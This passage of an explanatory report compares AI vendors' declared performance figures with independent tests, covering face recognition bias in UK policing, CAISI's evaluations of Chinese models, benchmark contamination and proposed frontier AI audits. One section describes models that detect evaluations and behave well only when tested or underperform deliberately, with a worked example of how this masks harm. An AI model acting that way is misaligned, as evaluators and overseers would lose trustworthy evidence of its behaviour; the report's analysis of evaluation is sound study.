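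Workado settled, so no court decided which figure was right. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, according to the FTC.

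The FTC held Workado to the 98% accuracy that the company itself had claimed. The complaint also alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. A seller without such evidence can break the law even if a later test confirms its number, which gives companies a reason to test before they advertise. But the FTC acts after customers have relied on a claim, and it can't examine every product on sale.

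### Continuous tests of face recognition

Unlike sepsis alerts and text detectors, face recognition has a public laboratory, NIST, that keeps testing new products. Developers send NIST software that it can run but not inspect. NIST runs the software on its own photographs and publishes the results under the developers' names. It updated its report on searches of large databases about once a month and used mugshots, profile views and webcam pictures (NIST, 2020). *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, far more than most buyers could manage in their own tests.

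This arrangement makes it harder to exaggerate. Every developer is tested on the same images, so none can pick an easy sample, and rivals can look up any advertised figure. Companies now use NIST's results in their marketing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in the latest test of database searches. A year earlier, ROC (2025) had called itself the leading American-made option based on results from the same programme. Both claims can be true, because NIST tests several tasks and a company can choose the ranking that suits it.

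A police force still can't tell from NIST's results how well its own system works. Developers mostly submit research prototypes, which may differ from the version a customer runs. The customer also chooses the threshold for a match and supplies the photographs, and its staff decide what to do with a match.

### The algorithm behind the UK police database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and software from the German company Cognitec returns possible matches. In 2019 Cognitec said NIST's tests had shown excellent performance on large collections of mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*.

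The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In the 3,513 searches where the person was in the database, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times, so Cognitec's claim held on good photographs.

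In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any match was false. Here the result depended on the threshold, the similarity score an image must exceed for the software to return it.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
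| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a setting of 0.80, Black women were about 100 times as likely as white women to get a false match. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women rests on very few errors, but the difference is too large to be chance. The strictest setting eliminated false matches, but a smaller inequality returned in missed matches. The system missed about 13% of searches for Black people who were in the database, against 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people.

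Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs raised the match threshold, then reversed the change the following month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads.

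It isn't clear how many of those leads were any good. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 lost only about 2 percentage points of the correct matches, while the police lost three-quarters of all their possible matches. Most of the lost matches may have been false, or police images may be so much worse than the laboratory's that even correct matches get low scores. The forces would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out.

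The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold they were using, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting for people who are in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold was about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The same document describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the Home Office and police had not told the regulator earlier.

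Cognitec replied that the police were using a 2020 version of its software, and that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. NIST's results support this general trend. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 submission, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

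The Home Office had already bought a replacement from IDEMIA. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and made no false matches, provided the threshold was within a certain range. The test used the same photographs on which the older software had shown bias, and the result is consistent with IDEMIA's high standing in NIST's tests.

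The new software may still make mistakes in police use. The laboratory found the ideal range of thresholds on the same images it used to report the perfect score, and it warns that lower-quality images may need a different setting. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, the true rate of false matches for Black women could still be as high as about 5%.

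The Home Office relies on a safeguard that officers must check whatever the software returns, and says a match is only intelligence, never evidence by itself. The laboratory did not test the officers. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know the rule, and that others made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

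Human checking could make the whole system much better or worse than the software alone, because an officer can reject most false matches by checking carefully but may also treat a similar face as proof. Police forces told their national council that they knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out people whom officers questioned and then cleared. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new legislation and an independent watchdog.

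### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. Employers that break the law can face civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's reviews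 and handling of complaints. The city promised improvements.

Here the declared and independent figures describe the city's enforcement, not the tools, and the 17 instances are only potential violations. But the difference matters to anyone who relies on the audits, because a company can easily avoid a bad result by publishing nothing. The department had particular trouble with employers that didn't disclose their use of AI, since applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about.

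Full compliance would not show whether the tools choose good employees. A bias audit mainly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 30% of the men and 24% of the women, the women's selection rate is 80% of the men's. A tool that chose people at random would do very well on this comparison but would be useless to the employer. Testing vendors' claims about finding the best candidates would require data on how hires performed on the job, including some whom the tool would have rejected.

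### How large is the usual gap?

These cases can't show the average gap between declared and independent results. Researchers have more reason to test a product that seems to be failing, and a large discrepancy makes a better paper or news story. The FTC looks for sellers that may have misled people, so its cases are little evidence about honest ones. Some of the claims included here held up, but the sample is still not representative.

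Medicine has the best evidence across many tools, because researchers there often distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, such as other patients at the same hospital. External validation uses data from somewhere else. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive care patients will get worse. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) included external validation.

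Among those that reported it, AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in the external data. The average hides a wide spread:

- In about half of the studies, AUROC fell by more than 0.05.
- In 5.5% of them, it rose by more than 0.05.
- The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

The typical drop of 0.037 can't be compared directly with the gap of at least 0.13 for Epic's first sepsis tool. Most of the models in the review were research projects, not products on sale, and the review accepted external tests by a model's own developers. Two public American datasets were also used in 83% of the externally validated studies, so many of the hospitals counted as new were the same from study to study.

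Results in other fields of medicine vary too. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists one model whose AUROC fell from 0.936 to about 0.83 and another that stayed at 0.86. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of tools for a rare eye cancer, reports that two of the three externally tested models did better on the new patients and the third did almost as well as before. The reviewers suggest that differences between the patient groups may explain the largest rise, from 0.864 to 0.931. A model can look better or worse in an external test because the new set of patients is easier or harder.

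Published external tests may also come disproportionately from developers who expected their models to pass. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious publication bias in the results they had, but could not measure the gap for the other 488 studies, which reported no external test.

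## How far do developers' own scores for general-purpose models hold up?

The scores developers publish for general-purpose models are often accurate, but they can still make a model look better than it is because developers choose the tests. Unlike a sepsis alert, which has a single task, a language model can write code, answer chemistry questions or attack a computer network, and no developer publishes results for everything its model can do.

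The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model scored 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, measured 90%. But CAISI concluded in May 2026 that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own scores put it close to them.

### What DeepSeek declared

In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek compares V4 Pro with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 is ahead on 13 of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both models, often by very little. CAISI interprets these results as showing that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

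DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest: V4 Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of the best US models, trailing them by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's test on 30 private coding tasks taken from its engineers' work, V4 Pro solved 67% and Opus 4.5, a model five months older, solved 70%. The disagreement is therefore over whether V4 Pro lags by three to six months or by eight.

### What CAISI measured

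CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and says it chose the set in advance instead of picking benchmarks by their results. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with all models at their highest or near-highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
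| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Solve advanced science problems | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
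| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition maths | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition maths | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Overall ability score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, while the ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. On long tasks, every model used the same simple agent program and had a limit on "weighted tokens", where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens while fixing a bug and reads 400,000 new ones. The program keeps resending the earlier conversation,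 so total input reaches 5 million tokens. The weighted total is 300,000 + 92,000 + 100,000 = 492,000, just under the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The limit for PortBench and the hacking challenges was 1 million.

CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so it can't show whether CAISI's agent program got V4 Pro's best performance on long tasks. DeepSeek warns that some agent programs may not benefit from the way V4 Pro keeps its earlier reasoning. CAISI says it preserved the reasoning, so this problem probably did not arise.

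### How much depends on the choice of tests?

Only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified appear in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's results. DeepSeek declared 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, about 7 percentage points more than CAISI measured. The gap is two and a half times the standard error CAISI later gave for its figure, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The two set-ups differed. DeepSeek used its own agent program and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent program and token budget. But Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower in CAISI's table than in DeepSeek's, so CAISI's set-up seems to have suited V4 Pro less well than Opus. V4 Pro may need more tokens to fix a bug, or DeepSeek's agent program may suit it better.

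The choice of benchmarks had a larger effect. V4 Pro averages 91% on CAISI's five science and maths benchmarks, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 at 89%, but only 49% on the other four, where Opus 4.6 averages 62%. The biggest gaps, of 14 to 17 points, are on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, none of which DeepSeek reported.

The size of Opus 4.6's lead also depends on how the scores are weighted. In a plain average of the nine scores, it leads by 5 points. CAISI gives each of its five areas equal weight, so the abstract puzzles count as much as all three maths tests together, and the lead grows to 8 points.

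None of this shows that DeepSeek hid bad results. It could not have run PortBench, and it published many scores on which its models lost to others. GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, shows a similar pattern to V4 Pro: it comes close to Opus 4.6 in science and maths but falls well behind on PortBench and hacking. This is probably partly because the maths tests have become too easy to separate strong models. One of CAISI's charts warrants more caution, because it compares the benchmarks DeepSeek reported with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged.

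### Item response theory

CAISI calculated the overall ability scores with a method based on item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because it estimates difficulty separately, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

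CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10. V4 Pro has an ability of 800, so it has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 800. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher. Dividing this by 173.7 gives θ − δ = 1.15 in the formula, so its chance of solving the same task is 1 / (1 + e^−1.15), or 76%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro and has a 93% chance.

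CAISI plotted the scores against release dates to convert the difference in points into months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The formula describes a model's ability with one number, so it gives the stronger model a better chance on every task. Opus 4.6 should therefore beat V4 Pro on every benchmark, but V4 Pro did better on four of the five in science and maths. The overall score is a reasonable summary of the whole set, but it would mislead a school that wanted a maths tutor.

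Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the method on simulated data under 18,000 conditions. Unlike exams for people, which usually have many students and few questions, AI benchmarks have few models and a great many tasks. They found that traditional ways of fitting the formula can become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster ones can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI fitted its scores to only 35 models, though it used a simple version of the method, with one number per task. A gap as large as the one between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be an artefact, but the 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain, since the margins of error are 28 and 46 points.

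### How many months behind?

Other evaluators found different lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared V4 Pro's hacking skills with those of older models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in an index of general ability.

| Evaluator | Basis of the estimate | Lag behind the leading models |
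|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own reasoning results for V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro on benchmarks in five areas | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro on a simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Average for the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |

All of these put V4 Pro, or open-weight models in general, behind the leaders, but the size of the lag is much less certain than "eight months" suggests. It also depends on when US companies happened to release their models.

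Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that they were about 8 to 10 months behind on 8 private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on 9 public ones. This gap is close to the difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's. One explanation is that public test questions have leaked into training data, but the private benchmarks may also test different or harder skills.

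### Should a government keep its tests private?

An outsider can't repeat a test without the questions. This is a serious objection here because Opus 4.6's nine scores total 43 points more than V4 Pro's, and 33 of those points come from PortBench and the semi-private puzzles. On the seven public benchmarks, Opus 4.6 leads by only about 1 point on average. DeepSeek also can't check whether a PortBench task is faulty or the marking unfair.

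Critics question CAISI's motives as well. The Decoder's news article *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's finding that the US lead is growing with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI's duties include assessing international competition in AI and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These duties give it a stake in how Chinese models perform, so its measurement isn't fully independent in the sense used for the X-ray tool.

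The argument for keeping test questions secret is that developers could train on published ones, by accident or on purpose, and nobody could then tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorization.

CAISI published its settings, its score on each benchmark and some findings that favour DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI has also promised a detailed description of PortBench. That would help, but it would be a better check if an evaluator outside the US government ran the test and promised to keep the tasks secret. CAISI could publish the old tasks whenever it replaces them.

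### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next full assessment found a similar gap. Z.ai described the coding ability of GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model, as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May evaluation. CAISI did confirm another of Z.ai's claims, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. Overall, it rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

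CAISI again reproduced some of the developer's figures, this time on GPQA-Diamond and a maths benchmark. As with V4 Pro, the conclusion the developer drew from its declared scores was a bigger problem than their accuracy.

An independent evaluation can be most useful where the developer has declared nothing. Z.ai published no scores for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking. In CAISI's tests, none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, but it never refused to help in a test of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

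The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, so its good results did not depend only on Moonshot's own tests.

A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking skills. One part, ExploitBench, asks a model to exploit 41 flaws in software used by the Chrome browser:

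| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Higher |
| Flaws exploited at the most serious level | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a simulated network attack of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, a worrying result for a model that people can download. The evaluation covered only hacking, so it doesn't refute Moonshot's scores. UK AISI and CAISI call it preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

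CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2, with a standard error of 0.9 points, about two weeks before it reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. Since a government laboratory's own figures can differ by more than 2 points, a buyer should give little weight to a 2-point lead.

### A check on a US model

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro also provides a partial check on Anthropic's scores. *DeepSeek-V4* lists Opus 4.6 at 91.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified. These are probably Anthropic's own figures, since DeepSeek mentions rerunning Opus 4.6 only on tests with very long texts. CAISI measured 91% and 79%, close to both listed scores.

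Two public benchmarks are a narrow basis for trusting every score that Anthropic publishes, and the comparison covers no other US developer. But it shows that CAISI's set-up does not greatly reduce every model's score, which makes V4 Pro's 7-point drop on SWE-Bench Verified more informative.

### What 40 technical reports contain

These cases cover a few prominent models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, looked at 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 that met the study's criteria.

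- 8 included any evaluation by a third party.
- 8 reran the rival models under one set-up.
- 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

Copying a rival's published score is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer may not have access to the rival's model. But it can make a difference in test set-up look like a difference between models. If one company gives its model 500 steps to fix a bug and its rival's published score comes from a test with 100, comparing the two scores doesn't show which model is better. Türkoğlu recommends that developers at least mark which scores they copied. Mistral 7B's developers went further and reran every comparison model themselves.

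Outsiders may have tested these models after the reports came out, so the study doesn't show that 80% of them went without independent testing. The 40 reports may also be better than average, because the sample left out models whose documentation linked to no paper. Two language models extracted the data, and a third resolved the differences between their results. A program confirmed that every quotation they used was genuine, but no person has yet checked whether they interpreted the quotations correctly.

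### Why the same model gets different scores

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions, or their answers, in training. SWE-Bench Verified uses bugs from public software projects, and the real fixes are online. Suppose a model can fix 60% of unfamiliar bugs but has memorised the fixes for 100 of a benchmark's 500 bugs. It solves those 100 and 240 of the other 400, so it scores 68%, compared with about 60% on a private test.

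Evaluators can look for memorised answers by rewording the questions, but a lower score on the reworded questions does not prove that the model had memorised the original answers. The model may have misunderstood the new wording. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) reports that small changes in wording can bias the measured performance of even strong models.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every score is correct. If two equally good models each win 20 of 40 benchmarks by chance, and one developer publishes its 20 wins but only 5 of its losses, its model appears to win 80% of the time. Small leads also get more attention than they deserve. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes its newer model as surpassing Anthropic's Opus 5 on a coding benchmark by 74.2% to 74.0%. On a test with 500 tasks, that difference would be one task.

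Changing the prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. CAISI ran the maths tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment with a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. It found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. A customer who types in a plain question may therefore get worse results.

Tools have a similar effect on agents. Independent evaluators may not adapt their tools to each model, which can understate its ability. AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably understates the ability of open-weight models slightly. A developer has an incentive to adapt its tools, and may spend weeks on a program that suits its own model.

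The amount of computing that a model can use before it answers makes an even bigger difference on some tests. DeepSeek published these scores for V4 Pro at three levels of reasoning:

| Benchmark | No extended reasoning | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
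| Apex (very hard maths) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

A company that turns off reasoning to save money gets a much weaker model than the one that earned the headline scores. The table also gives a possible reason for CAISI's lower result on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI requested maximum reasoning, but its result was close to the score DeepSeek reports with no reasoning, which could happen if the token budget often ran out. To settle the question, CAISI would have to publish how often the budget ran out.

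Developers also have some choice in how they score their models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro got 67.9% on the original version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and about 72% on a subset that others had checked for faults. DeepSeek put the lower figure in its main table. Z.ai says in its notes on *GLM-5.3* that it removed some of one benchmark's original checks against cheating because they raised false alarms. That may have been the right decision, but the result is not directly comparable with scores under the original rules. To prevent cheating on another benchmark, Z.ai let the agent visit only a short list of websites that it needed to install software.

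### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, for example because the companies and people in the test are obviously invented. This matters most for safety results, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. A model that detects a maths test still has to solve the problems to score well, though it could deliberately do badly.

Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of ordinary situations of a certain kind. If it recognises that it is being tested in 60% of tests and always behaves well in those, evaluators will see harm in only 4% of tests. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

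A low rate of harm in a test is therefore weaker evidence if the model often mentions that it is being tested. Evaluators can search its written reasoning for such remarks, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic, or compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use. Usually only the developer has the records needed for that comparison.

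## Who audits the leading AI developers, and how independent are the auditors?

A few non-profit organisations and government institutes examine the leading AI developers, usually with each company's permission and on terms it has negotiated. US law requires listed companies to hire an outside accountant to audit their accounts, but no federal law requires a similar check of an AI company's safety claims. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise does not specify how thorough the audits will be or whether the public will see the findings.

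Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, but many safety claims concern things that only the company can show them. If a developer says that it tests every model before its own staff start using it, or that its models are safe from theft, questioning the public chatbot can't confirm either claim. An auditor has to examine the company's records, computers and decisions.

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

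In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent private organisations audit the leading AI developers. They call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An audit would verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. It would therefore test the product and examine the organisation, as the hospital wanted for its X-ray suppliers.

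The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product. A public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions.
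- The product changes after the audit. A new tool or a looser filter can alter what a system does, even if the model underneath stays the same.
- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software splits the request into harmless-looking steps.
- Security is strong in one place and weak in another. A thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded computer gets it without the public version's filters.

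Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of how a company used its computers could reveal a large training run it had not disclosed, and interviews could show whether staff follow the written rules. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

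An audit that lasts a few weeks cannot support the same conclusions as one that takes years. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
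|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, some with filters off; a few internal documents; key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; incident and decision records; staff from several departments | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
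| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any process or decision; live monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

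The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. AAL-4 is meant for situations where no one can assume a company is honest, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

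At AAL-2, a lot depends on how the auditor samples. Suppose a company gave its staff 40 new versions of its models in a year and skipped the required safety test for four of them. An auditor who checks ten versions at random has this chance of picking none of the four:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor would therefore miss the problem about three times in ten. If the company chose the ten versions, the auditor might miss it every time, and no sample would catch a 41st version that the company left off the list. So an AAL-2 auditor still has to assume the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the list with records of computer use.

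A certificate can also go out of date within days if the company changes its system. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters such as management could be reviewed yearly, while automated checks would monitor the public service continuously. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

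### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a much less specific form of audit. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed for its AI business, xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

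- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

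The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

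The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
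| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The wording on the board is weaker than the rest. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

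A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing the deadlines. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Those standards are internal, so each company can write its own. An auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standards even if they are weak, much as Company A's X-ray tool passed a threshold that Company A had set.

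Even so, the accord has some value. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors, and both have now publicly promised to hire an outside assessor. A board committee that receives the auditor's report directly would also find it hard to claim later that it had not been told about a problem.

### What laws and codes require

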